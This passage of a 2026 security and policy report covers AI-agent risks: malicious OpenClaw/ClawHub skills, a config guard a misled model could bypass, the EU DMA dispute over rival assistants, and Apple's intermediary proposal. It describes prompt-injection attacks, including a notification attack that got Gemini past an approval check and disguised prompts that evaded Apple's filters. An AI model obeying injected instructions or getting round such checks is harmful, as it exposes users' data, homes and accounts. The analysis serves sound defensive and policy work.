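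Anyone who can message an OpenClaw agent with tools can use that agent's authority, and by default an agent outside a sandbox can read every conversation on the same Gateway, including other users'. Version 2.0 added shared sessions with different levels of access, but the developers warn that these controls are not a security boundary (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). OpenClaw advises people who don't trust one another to run separate Gateways.

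Even a fixed rule can have gaps. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a control meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. Developers kept the list of protected settings by hand, and the software gained new settings faster than they updated the list. The control protected every listed setting, but a misled model with access to the owner's configuration tool could use unlisted ones to make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands or forwarded credentials. A list of permitted changes would have been safer because it would have blocked changes to new settings by default.

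### Uneven updates

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, but OpenClaw's users have to install each fix themselves. Before version 2.0, the project published 106 releases in 230 days and then none for nearly seven weeks, according to Rudolph. The next release contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted.

Users have some good reasons to wait before installing an update that large. Version 2.0 moves conversation records into a new format, and anyone who returns to an older version can't see conversations from after the move. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an earlier redesign that broke many skills at once because OpenClaw had no stable, versioned interface for them. A user who depends on a skill that an update would break may prefer to keep the old version despite its security flaws.

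Skills have their own updates, and ClawHub does not repair other people's code, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Attackers can also use updates to add malicious code. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on research by the security company Zenity Labs into attackers who copied AI skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of people affected may be much lower, since one person can download a skill repeatedly and the ClawHavoc attackers had faked their download counts.

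### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub's first major change was to send every published skill to VirusTotal. OpenClaw said in its announcement that the marketplace would approve harmless skills automatically, put warnings on suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan everything daily. It also acknowledged that a skill can use plain language to make an agent do harm without matching any known malware.

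Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs, much as the ClawHavoc skills did. The security company JFrog had publicly described a third in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two skills exploited the agent's role as an adviser and a buyer, and neither needed to steal a password. One made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the products at any time. The other had many users' agents pool cryptocurrency in a wallet that the skill's operator controlled. ClawHub removed all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

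In June, ClawHub began running its checks before skills are published. It also added a scanner, SkillSpector, whose findings are advisory and don't block a skill on their own. Every skill now has a Skill Card that lists who published it, what it can do and what the scan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information itself rather than relying on the publisher's description.

ClawHub's rules now forbid disguised installation commands and bulk publishing of low-effort skills, both of which resemble methods used in the February campaigns. OpenClaw also prohibits publishers from manipulating download figures and other signs of trust. The marketplace checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers and can warn an account and later ban it automatically.

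By late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed three parts to each skill's audit: ClawHub's own risk analysis (ClawScan), SkillSpector, and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. VirusTotal was no longer on the list, although it had flagged most of the malicious skills in May. If ClawHub has stopped using it, the other scanners have to catch known malware without its database. A.I.G also could not inspect one kind of compiled file because of a flaw, so ClawHub was rejecting skills that contained such files until Tencent released a fix. According to the documentation, a "Pass" is reassuring, but users should still apply their own judgement.

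### Can outsiders find and repair the flaws?

The best argument for an open agent is that outsiders can examine it. Koi could read every skill on ClawHub, and OpenClaw has published its scan results for other researchers to study. In June, OpenClaw also released ClawScan as open-source software, which lets outsiders test the scanner too (pkg.go.dev, *ClawScan*, 2026). Apple, by contrast, has not published the factors that determine when Siri asks for confirmation.

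Outsiders have also helped with repairs. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. In June, the company Manifold Security reported that 23 of 1,508 ClawHub listings had names suggesting that OpenClaw or ClawHub had published them. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) also covers the case. There was no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on the day of the report and removed the listings within two days, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*.

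But public code protects people only if someone reads it and acts on what they find. The incomplete list of protected settings was in public code, and the malicious skill stayed available for more than a month after JFrog described it.

OpenClaw has an address for security reports, which the Android research frameworks lacked. The project normally takes no action on a report of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is reasonable, since nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. But if an email tricks an agent into forwarding private mail that the agent was allowed to read and send, the project may not count this as a vulnerability, which leaves the user to prevent it.

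### Does choice make users safer?

An OpenClaw user can replace a model that is easy to mislead, while someone with a built-in assistant usually has to wait for its maker to replace the model. Gray Swan's tests of many models showed that they can differ greatly in how easily they are misled.

Users can also run the model on their own computer, which keeps their messages from an AI company. If they run only the Gateway locally, an outside model provider still receives every message, even in OpenClaw's incognito mode, as Pogorelec points out. Choosing a local model for privacy may also mean less resistance to attack, because the most resistant models in published tests are commercial ones that run on their developers' servers. A local model can still follow instructions in a hostile email, and the agent can still send data out.

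Isolation is a more dependable advantage. A user can put the agent on a separate computer with its own accounts and little private data. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw inside a protected environment with stricter network and data access settings, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*. ZeroClaw, a related open-source project, restricts the commands that can send data over the network. These options exist because anyone may modify the software. They don't protect people who keep OpenClaw's default settings, and people who know little about security are probably the least likely to change them.

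### Does variety contain the damage?

OpenClaw users run different models, versions and settings, so an attack that works on one installation may fail on another. With a built-in assistant, the same malicious email might mislead nearly every user's agent.

This protection disappears when different installations share a component. In early 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's publishing credentials for Axios, a software package that many programs use, and released a malicious version. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that this version reached OpenClaw installations and that a security company found evidence of the malicious code running on affected computers. The choice of model made no difference, because the attack didn't involve misleading a model.

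OpenClaw and two related projects, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, can all use skills from ClawHub, so one malicious skill can reach users of all three agents. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* notes that OpenClaw has access to ClawHub switched on by default, but users of ZeroClaw and NanoClaw have to install it themselves.

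## The European dispute over access for rival assistants

OpenClaw's users can give an agent almost any access to their computers. On a phone, the platform owner decides what another developer's assistant may do, but European Union law limits that power. In July 2026, regulators ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants, and Google has challenged the order in court. Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU, arguing that it can't safely give rivals the access regulators would require.

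### What the law requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for gatekeepers, large platforms that businesses depend on to reach consumers. The European Commission enforces the law and decides which products it covers. The rules have applied to Google's Android since March 2024. According to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026), they also cover the iPhone and iPad, but not the Mac or the Vision Pro headset, because the Commission has not classified Apple as a gatekeeper for those two products.

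Article 6(7) of the DMA, an interoperability rule, requires a gatekeeper to give other developers effective access, free of charge, to the features its operating system controls. This access must be equal to the access the gatekeeper's own services have. If Gemini can operate other apps on an Android phone, a rival assistant must be able to do so too.

The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or other features, but it must justify any such measure.

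This exception may not cover prompt injection, because an attack on an agent can leave the operating system undamaged. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward private mail, every permission may have worked as designed. According to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission interpreted the exception narrowly in a March 2025 decision about how iPhones work with other companies' devices. The Commission concluded that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but had settled on integrity alone. Under that interpretation, a gatekeeper could have trouble defending a restriction meant mainly to protect a user's mailbox.

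### Eleven features of Android

The European Commission opened proceedings on Android in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on July 16. The procedure specifies what Google must do to comply. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the procedure is legally binding, but doesn't assess whether Google has broken the law and can't lead to a fine.

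The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission sorts into four groups:

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button | Open when the user holds the button down | No |
| Invocation | Wake words | Start when the user says a phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Context | App data stored on the device | Search the data that apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
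| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured app actions | Call operations that apps have declared | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as Bluetooth or screen brightness | Yes |
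| Resources | Built-in AI models | Use models that come with the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | Other on-device models | Run its own models under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features because it lists access to Google's own apps separately. The Commission puts that access under structured app actions and names eight apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Messages.

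Google must offer all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. Rivals' access has to work as well as Google's, and Google can't limit it to the assistant the user has chosen as the default. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

The European Commission also forbids unnecessarily cumbersome settings and extra friction for users. This affects security because many defences against a misled agent work by interrupting the user. Google can presumably still require a confirmation or impose a technical limit that applies to every assistant, including Gemini, but it would have more trouble justifying a warning that appears only when someone uses a competitor's assistant.

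App makers choose which structured actions and stored data to share with assistants. For screen automation, which Android provides through Computer Control, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. Assistants from several companies might therefore operate a shop's app through its screen even if the shop has declared no actions for agents.

### The case for competition

The Commission expects assistants to become one of the main ways people use their phones. About 60 percent of European mobile users have Android devices, and Google already uses those devices to distribute Gemini. It also gives Gemini features that are almost entirely unavailable to assistants that users install themselves.

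Those features depend on one another. Wolters Kluwer describes a loop in which the user calls the assistant, the assistant takes in the context, and then it acts, using the phone's computing resources throughout. Google controls every stage, so a restriction at any one could make a rival uncompetitive. For example, an assistant that can read the guesthouse's email but can't reply to it is a poor substitute for Gemini.

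The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a broader argument for interoperability. In response to a European court ruling that held Apple to its interoperability obligations, Budington (2026) writes in *European Court* that interoperability lets users choose the application that serves them best, instead of leaving the choice to the device's manufacturer or the largest company in the market.

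Competition could also help security directly, because a user whose phone comes with an easily misled assistant could switch to one that is harder to mislead. The Commission mentions that users may choose services with better privacy and security. But most people have no practical way to compare how easily assistants are misled, and they may choose the one that does the most.

### Certification for the sensitive features

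The April draft would have opened the most powerful features to almost any app. The final decision lets Google limit five of them to services that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google can't add commercial conditions, and its criteria must be objective and apply equally to everyone.

According to Wolters Kluwer, an assistant must have reasoning abilities advanced enough to interpret what a user wants and act on it, which should exclude a simple game that requests control of other apps. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would naturally include prompt injection. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking the assistant's resilience.

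Google or an independent certifier can assess an application, and must finish within four weeks. Services that don't use AI can apply for access through a separate process.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for consultation |
| May 1, 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| August 1, 2027 | Open the features to rivals, as part of Android 18 |
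| August 1, 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, as part of Android 19 |

After certifying an assistant, Google can temporarily suspend its access to the five features only if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause serious and immediate harm to users. This wording fits a dishonest developer better than an honest one whose assistant turns out to be easy to hijack. If researchers find such a weakness, Google may have to revoke the assistant's certification or wait for the developer to fix the problem.

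Certification applies to nearly everything that lets an assistant act, but not to ambient data such as live screen contents. An assistant with that access can see private messages and text written by strangers. If it can also connect to the internet, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta without being certified. The main barrier in this case is that the user must first consent, under the same conditions that apply to Google's services.

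### Can anyone test whether an assistant is hardened?

Wolters Kluwer criticises the scheme for returning to Google much of the discretion that the law was meant to remove. Google defines the detailed conditions, approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. A company that depends on a competitor for all these decisions may reasonably doubt that it will be treated fairly. The five features are also almost exactly the ones that matter most to a rival, because they let an assistant perceive and act.

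The analysis also finds a conflict with the Commission's 2025 decision on the iPhone. In that decision, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper could not decide which third parties should benefit from Article 6(7). It also rejected measures based only on a lack of trust in outsiders, because nobody else can verify whether a gatekeeper trusts someone. The new conditions about a developer's reputation and procedures come close to assessing trust. The most likely explanation, according to the analysis, is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the earlier case. That distinction seems sensible, because AI agents, unlike headphones, can take instructions from strangers' emails.

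Another objection is that "adequately hardened" is difficult to measure. A regulator can check whether an app has a certain permission or whether a programming interface works as documented, but there is no such test for hardening. Someone has to judge each assistant, which will be slower and less consistent.

An independent tester could partly answer this by running the same attacks on Gemini and every applicant and publishing the success rates. But a threshold would mean little unless the terms also specified the attacker, the number of attempts and the kind of task. Attackers also keep improving, as Gray Swan's tests of Opus 5 showed, so an unchanged assistant could pass a test in May and fail a newer one in September.

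The reverse problem is just as likely, because developers often replace the model inside an assistant. A certificate for one model is weak evidence about the next, but a new four-week assessment for every model would leave rivals far behind Gemini unless Google also had to wait. The certification terms will need to cover model replacements, and they should also specify whether Gemini has to pass the same tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest attack success rate in *MobileWorldSafety*, so a strict threshold could have excluded an assistant based on that model.

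Outsiders will also see less of the process than the draft proposed. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final decision routinely requires them only for the final report on each feature, though the Commission can request them for the others. Wolters Kluwer compares the result to a police patrol, because the regulator has to look for problems itself. If more reports had been published, competitors could have read them and complained, which would have worked like a fire alarm.

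The final decision is also less specific about technology. For several features, the draft named programming interfaces that Google would have to open, while the final version describes what rivals must be able to achieve. This gives Google more freedom to choose a secure design, but the Commission may need to test how a rival's assistant performs compared with Gemini, instead of checking whether a particular interface exists.

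### Google's challenge

Google has challenged the Android order and a separate order to share search data with competitors. It filed both cases at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, arguing that the orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

News of the challenges came in late September 2026. The more detailed privacy objection in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) is that rivals could receive people's search queries without sufficient anonymisation. This objection concerns the search order and isn't evidence that rival assistants are dangerous.

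Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). This is true of installing apps, but the Commission's main point is about what those apps can do once installed. A person can install ChatGPT on an Android phone but can't give it the powers that Gemini has, such as Computer Control.

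### Apple's security argument

Apple has published the most detailed security case against the Android measures. It was responding in May to the Commission's draft, before the Commission added certification (Apple, 2026). The measures have no legal effect on Apple, but the company warned against applying them to iPhones.

Apple's argument starts with sandboxing, which normally confines an attacker who takes over one app to that app's contents. The draft would have let any app call other apps' actions and imitate a user's taps in them. An attacker who misled one assistant could then reach the user's bank, messages and files through it. The operating system would also have trouble stopping the attack, because the assistant's malicious taps would look like ordinary use.

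Apple cites a March 2026 study in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable to instructions hidden in emails, documents and code. It also says that every language model is vulnerable to indirect injection, but the study it cites for this tested direct injection and found 17 of 18 models vulnerable. The general point is still sound, since every major developer has reported or suffered successful attacks.

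The company's real-world examples support a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. They include a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could expose a user's personal data after a single click, and excessive default permissions on Google's Vertex AI platform. These are good evidence that connecting agents to private data is dangerous. But both were weaknesses in large technology companies' own products, so they don't show that a rival's agent is more dangerous than the platform owner's.

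Several assistants on one phone can be riskier than one. Suppose a user lets three assistants read the same inbox, and a hostile email has an independent 1 percent chance of misleading each. The chance that it misleads at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. If one assistant is much easier to mislead than the others, the attacker needs to mislead only that one. A platform owner can fix its own assistant but has to wait for another company to fix a rival's.

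Apple also objected to letting an assistant display content over the app in use. A malicious assistant could put a fake login prompt on top of a banking app and use a screenshot to make the copy convincing. Zhang and colleagues used fake login pages to deceive agents on Android in much the same way.

Wake words add a route that doesn't involve text. In 2017, a question to Google's assistant in a Burger King television advertisement made speakers in viewers' homes respond. If several apps listen for phrases that their developers or users have chosen, accidental and deliberate activations could become more common. A false activation may only annoy the user if the assistant answers a question, but it can also send a recording or screenshot to a company the user didn't mean to contact.

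### Consent as a safeguard

Apple complained that the draft left consent as users' only real protection. The draft let developers describe in their own words how they would use data and ask for consent inside their own apps, and it required Google to avoid unnecessary repeated prompts.

The evidence for this complaint is strong. Apple cites a survey in which 90 percent of 205 people gave AI agents more access than was appropriate. When an agent falsely described unnecessary data as required, 78.2 percent agreed to share it. These results are consistent with the studies of confirmation prompts.

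A user's consent also affects people who never agreed to the access, because a mailbox contains other people's messages and an attacker who takes over an assistant can use it to deceive the user's contacts. Apple compares relying on individual consent to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

However, platform owners also rely on consent, including for Siri and Gemini. Apple's position would have better support from a control that only the platform owner can enforce and that works even when the user isn't paying attention. Sandboxing and Computer Control's limits on which apps an agent can open are both such controls. Google could apply those limits to certified rivals too.

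The July decision addresses much of the submission. Google no longer has to give every app access to the five restricted features, and it can help assess applicants and can suspend harmful ones. Apple had also objected that the draft gave vetting to independent third parties instead of the platform owner, and the final decision gives both a role.

Besides raising security concerns, Apple's submission argues at length that the measures would let competitors use expensive technology for free and would interfere with intellectual property, including on-device models that cost billions of dollars to develop. These objections may be legitimate, but a safer design for rival assistants would not resolve them.

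### The Trusted System Agent

On June 8, 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that the feature would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple writes in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. The watch version needs an iPhone with Siri AI, so it won't be available to EU users either.

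Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let rival assistants reach the same features and capabilities as Siri AI. Under this plan, Apple would launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal it made.

The May submission describes what appears to be the same idea under the name "trusted OS agent". Suppose a user asks a rival assistant to reply to the guesthouse with an arrival time:

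1. The rival asks Apple's agent for the guesthouse's email and the relevant train times, instead of searching the mailbox and calendar itself.
2. Apple's agent limits the request to what the task needs and leaves out particularly sensitive material.
3. The rival drafts a reply and asks Apple's agent to send it.
4. Apple's agent checks the proposed action, asks the user to confirm if necessary, and sends the message.

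If the email contains an instruction to collect bank statements, the rival's model may still follow it. But the rival can't directly access the statements, and Apple's agent can refuse a request unrelated to the guesthouse. Applying least privilege to each request in this way would probably give much better protection than one broad permission the user granted months earlier.

The design is less reliable against changes to the details of a permitted action. The user wanted to reply to the guesthouse, so Apple's agent might not detect that an attacker has changed the address. The intermediary could also be vulnerable. Apple describes it as "AI-native" and expects it to translate other models' natural-language output into actions on the phone. If a language model does this work, hostile text that passes through the rival could mislead Apple's agent too. The design's level of protection depends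 on which checks ordinary software enforces.

Apple has also proposed that rivals' models answer requests without retaining the user's data, much as Private Cloud Compute does for Siri, according to trend.at. This would reduce the harm from a later breach of a rival's servers. It would also prevent the rival from building up knowledge of the user on those servers that could make its assistant more useful.

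The proposal raises a competition problem because Apple would control the channel through which its rivals work. If Apple's agent often refused a rival's requests, misinterpreted them or took several seconds longer than Siri, users would blame the rival. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a refusal protected the user or Siri. The proposal would be easier to accept if Siri had to use the same agent under the same rules.

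### Who is keeping Siri AI out of Europe?

ABC News published *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) the day after Apple's announcement. The Commission says Apple asked for an exemption from the law and offered no solution that complied with it. In *Siri AI en Europe*, Lefebvre (2026) wrote in August that the Commission's account in its published questions and answers is rather different from Apple's.

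Apple sees 18 months as the time it takes to build a safe system for rivals, but a regulator could see the same proposal as an exemption that lets Siri AI become established before anyone can compete with it.

The Android timetable makes the Commission's position look less absolute. Google got more than a year to open most of the features and two years for simultaneous wake words, and the decision doesn't require it to withdraw Gemini in the meantime. Apple could fairly ask why it can't have a similar period. One difference is that Google's features were already in use when the Commission specified how to open them, whereas Apple wanted approval to launch a new feature before rivals had access to it.

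Siri AI launched in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro, which shows that European law does not ban it and that Apple does not consider it unsafe for Europeans to use. The obstacle on the iPhone is the obligation to give rivals comparable access, which does not apply to the Mac.

Apple is willing to offer Siri AI on the Mac, where users can install powerful agents from other developers, such as OpenClaw. If the mere presence of such agents made Siri AI unacceptable, Apple would have had reason to withhold it from the Mac too.

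But Apple's argument is about what it would have to build for those agents, and the Mac doesn't test that because Apple has no duty there to give rivals the access that Siri has to personal data and other apps. Malicious OpenClaw skills have also stolen data from Mac users' computers, so the Mac isn't evidence that open access is harmless. The Mac launch therefore weakens the claim that Apple had no choice, but it doesn't show how dangerous an iPhone with several deeply connected assistants would be.

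Talks have continued without a public agreement. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, held a video call on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Cook's successor, John Ternus, said in Berlin in December that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone while preserving privacy and security. By then the dispute had spread to Apple's new smart-home display, the Homeview, which had been on sale elsewhere for several weeks but was not available in the EU.

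## What closed and open platforms have and have not prevented

Apple's argument in Europe rests on the claim that an agent is safer when one company controls the device, the operating system and the app store. The claim is stronger for some kinds of attack than for others. A platform owner can do a lot to stop a malicious app, because the app needs permissions from the operating system and usually has to be accepted into the owner's store. The owner can do much less to stop a malicious email, because it arrives through a mail app that the owner and the user have already approved.

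| Attack | What a platform owner can block | What an open platform can do instead | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages and web pages | Some of the risky actions that follow, but not the text itself | Let users choose a more resistant model or give the agent its own mailbox | Researchers have misled Gemini and Copilot, both products of platform owners |
| Malicious apps | Known malware, many counterfeits, and apps that draw over other apps | Scan apps from every source, verify developers and support well-run independent stores | Harmful apps are more common outside Google Play, but many also get into it |
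| Malicious add-ons | Instruction files from unknown authors, by accepting only actions that reviewed apps declare | Scan the marketplace and run add-ons in a sandbox | Audits of ClawHub found hundreds of malicious skills, but no similar audit of actions declared to Siri or Gemini seems to be public |
| Misused system channels | Use of debugging and accessibility channels, by giving agents a dedicated one | Run the agent on a separate device with little private data | Zhang and colleagues' attacks on five Android frameworks, which nobody appears to have repeated on Google's Computer Control |
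| Theft of data through permitted actions | Transfers that break a fixed rule, but not those that look like normal use | Enforce the same kind of rule in the agent's own software, as CaMeL does | EchoLeak got past Microsoft's protections, while CaMeL's rules work without control of the operating system |

### Chat messages that misled Gemini

Google strengthened Gemini after researchers hijacked it through calendar invitations in 2025. One of them, Or Yair, then tried again with ordinary chat messages. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how instructions in a user's notifications could mislead Gemini's voice assistant when it read them. The attacker didn't need a malicious app on the phone, because the notification could come from WhatsApp, Slack, a text message or any other app through which they could reach the user.

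In one version, Gemini read out a fake message and attributed it to a real contact. The attacker didn't need to know any contact's name, because Gemini could take one from the other notifications, so the same text could work on many people. People are most likely to use this feature when they aren't holding the phone, for example while driving, and can't easily check what they hear.

Getting Gemini to act was harder, and Google's new defences stopped Yair's older technique every time. Yair concluded that the defences probably checked whether the user's last reply made sense as approval for Gemini's next action. He got around this by having the user say yes to a harmless question, which the system counted as approval for something else. Gemini then opened the windows of a connected home, started a Zoom video stream, saved a false fact to its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read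 the user's recent messages. The memory and scheduling attacks had not worked in the calendar research.

Yair reported the flaw on August 17, 2025. Google confirmed on November 14 that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique on real victims.

Google's control of Android did not prevent these attacks, and its fix was a probabilistic defence that another developer could have built. Having one company responsible for repairs did help, since Google dealt with the problem for all its users within three months.

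No one seems to have publicly demonstrated a stranger's message taking over Siri AI, or an attack designed specifically for Gemini's screen automation.

### RSAC's test of Apple's on-device model

Before Siri AI existed, researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, tested a smaller Apple model. Apple builds this model into its operating systems and lets apps send it text. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* reports that apps appear to have no direct access to the model's internals, and that every request appears to pass through two filters, one for the incoming text and one for the reply. Only a platform owner can impose filters on every app in this way.

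The researchers built 100 test prompts. Each combined an ordinary task, such as correcting spelling, with text from Wikipedia and an instruction to produce an offensive sentence. They disguised the instruction to get it past the filters. The attack succeeded in 76 of the 100 tests, according to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*

RSAC reported the problem to Apple on October 15, 2025. Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on March 24, 2026. RSAC saw no sign that attackers had used the technique. Outsiders can't tell how much harder the attack has become, because RSAC gives no success rate for the updated systems and, as AppleInsider notes, Apple hasn't publicly described its changes in detail.

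In this test, the researchers submitted adversarial prompts through the operating system. They did not show that a stranger's email could take over Siri. They argue, plausibly, that an attacker could put similar text in an email or web page that an app then passes to the model. The harm would depend on what data and functions the app's developer had connected to the model. For example, an app that summarises web pages might display a phishing message, while a fitness app might expose health records.

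The 76 percent figure is also a poor guide to Siri AI, which asks users to confirm some actions and, according to Scientific American, uses a newer generation of models. The test does show that filters can fail even when no app can avoid them.

### Malware inside and outside official stores

The strongest argument for a platform owner's control over apps is protection against malicious ones. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reports "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play", where sideloading means installing an app from outside the official store. In August 2025, Google had put the figure at more than 50 times for apps sideloaded from the internet.

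Google doesn't say, for either figure, what it counts as malware, whether it counts apps or installations, or how it treats reputable independent stores. The increase from 50 to 90 may therefore reflect a change in definition.

Other comparisons give very different ratios:

| Source | What it measures | Google Play | Outside Google Play | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Devices with a potentially harmful app | 0.08% of devices that used only Play | Not given directly | 8 |
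| *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) | Installations of unwanted apps | 0.6% | 3.2% from other stores, 3.8% from the web | 5 to 6 |
| Lookout's *Android and The Sideloading Security Gap* (2026) | Apps containing malware | 0.03% | 3% | 100 |

Lookout sells protection against sideloaded malware and doesn't explain how it chose the apps it analysed. Its figures count every app equally and don't show how many people installed each one.

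*How Did That Get In My Phone?* gives a fuller picture because it tracks installations on 12 million devices, although its data are from 2019 and it counts unwanted apps, a category that includes more than malware. Play had the lowest rate of unwanted apps among the large sources, but it supplied 67 percent of unwanted installations because it supplied 87 percent of all installations.

The independent stores run by Amazon and Vivo were almost as safe as Play, so a company other than Google can evidently run a fairly safe store for Android apps. Users of some other independent stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. Apps that phone makers and mobile carriers had preinstalled accounted for 6 percent of unwanted installations.

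Google's comparison leaves out how many people get malware from Play itself. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) cites Zscaler research that found 239 malicious apps in the store, with 42 million downloads between June 2024 and May 2025. Another team found 224 apps that committed advertising fraud, with more than 38 million downloads. One person can download several apps, so these figures don't give the number of victims.

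Google also reports that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million apps that violated its policies off Play, and that its scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from elsewhere. Calculating rates from these totals would require knowing how many apps Google checked from each source. Still, the scanner is good evidence that an open platform can protect people who install apps from outside the main store. Google says a related feature blocked 266 million risky installation attempts that year.

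Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* reports 15 to 47 times more infections on Android than on the iPhone. The two operating systems differ in many ways besides their app stores, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of app review or a ban on sideloading.

None of these figures measures the danger to agents in particular. Malware scanners missed the app that diverted agents' taps in *Mind the Gap*, so it would probably have counted as clean.

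Google is trying to improve security without closing its platform by verifying developers. Verification took effect for participating stores in the first four countries on September 30, 2026. People can still install unregistered apps through a longer procedure, which includes a restart and a 24-hour wait, according to Android Authority. The delay should help people whom a scammer is pressuring to install something immediately. It will do less to protect people from an app they want to install, such as a notes app with a hidden function.

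### Apps that used an assistant's permissions

A malicious app can sometimes get around its own restrictions by using an assistant with more access. Siri AI, for example, can send a photo through a messaging app that has no access to the user's photo library. Siri asks for the user's consent before it passes on personal information.

The developer and security researcher Guilherme Rambo bypassed this check in the test version of macOS 27 (Ben, 2026, *Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?*). A faulty permission check let an app fake both the user's request and the user's consent. In demonstrations, Rambo obtained private photos and location data and unlocked a door connected to Apple Home. Rambo reported the flaw on July 31, and Apple fixed it before releasing macOS 27. Rambo's account does not show that the attack worked on an iPhone.

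Meta's Muse, a third-party agent on the Mac, had a similar weakness. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) reported in September that the researcher Patrick Wardle had found the flaw. An attacker who already had access to the Mac could redirect the user's voice prompts, insert other prompts and potentially use Muse's permissions to reach private data.

Both cases involve an attacker on a Mac who exploits an assistant's broader access, which makes them unusually easy to compare. They suggest that first-party and third-party agents can have similar problems. The main difference was timing. Apple's months of public testing gave Rambo a chance to find the flaw before most people had the software, while Wardle's finding became public two weeks after Muse launched. Another developer could also run a long public test, so this advantage doesn't depend on owning the operating system.

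In July, Google had a bug that let someone holding a locked Android phone use Gemini to send text and WhatsApp messages without the PIN (Priyadarshini, 2026, *This Android lock screen bug lets anyone text using Gemini*). A platform owner is well placed to make an assistant respect the lock screen, but it can still implement the check incorrectly.

Flaws in permission and lock-screen checks are easier to fix than prompt injection because they are ordinary programming errors. They are also a reason users need ways to limit an assistant's access in advance, since asking for more confirmations won't help if an app can fake them.

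iOS 27.2 lets users exclude apps from Siri AI (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*). Apple added this control in October, after Siri AI had shipped. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked for it earlier in the year. OpenClaw users can get a similar result by not connecting an account, though a skill or a shell command may still be able to reach data elsewhere on the computer.

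### Why a count of known flaws is misleading

Researchers have published far fewer attacks on Siri AI than on OpenClaw, but that alone doesn't mean Siri AI is safer. The number of published flaws depends on how many exist, how hard people look, and how much of the system they can see.

Suppose a closed agent has 40 serious flaws and an open agent has 20. If outsiders find and publish 10 percent of the closed agent's flaws and half of the open agent's, the public will know of four flaws in the closed agent and ten in the open one, although the closed agent has twice as many in total.

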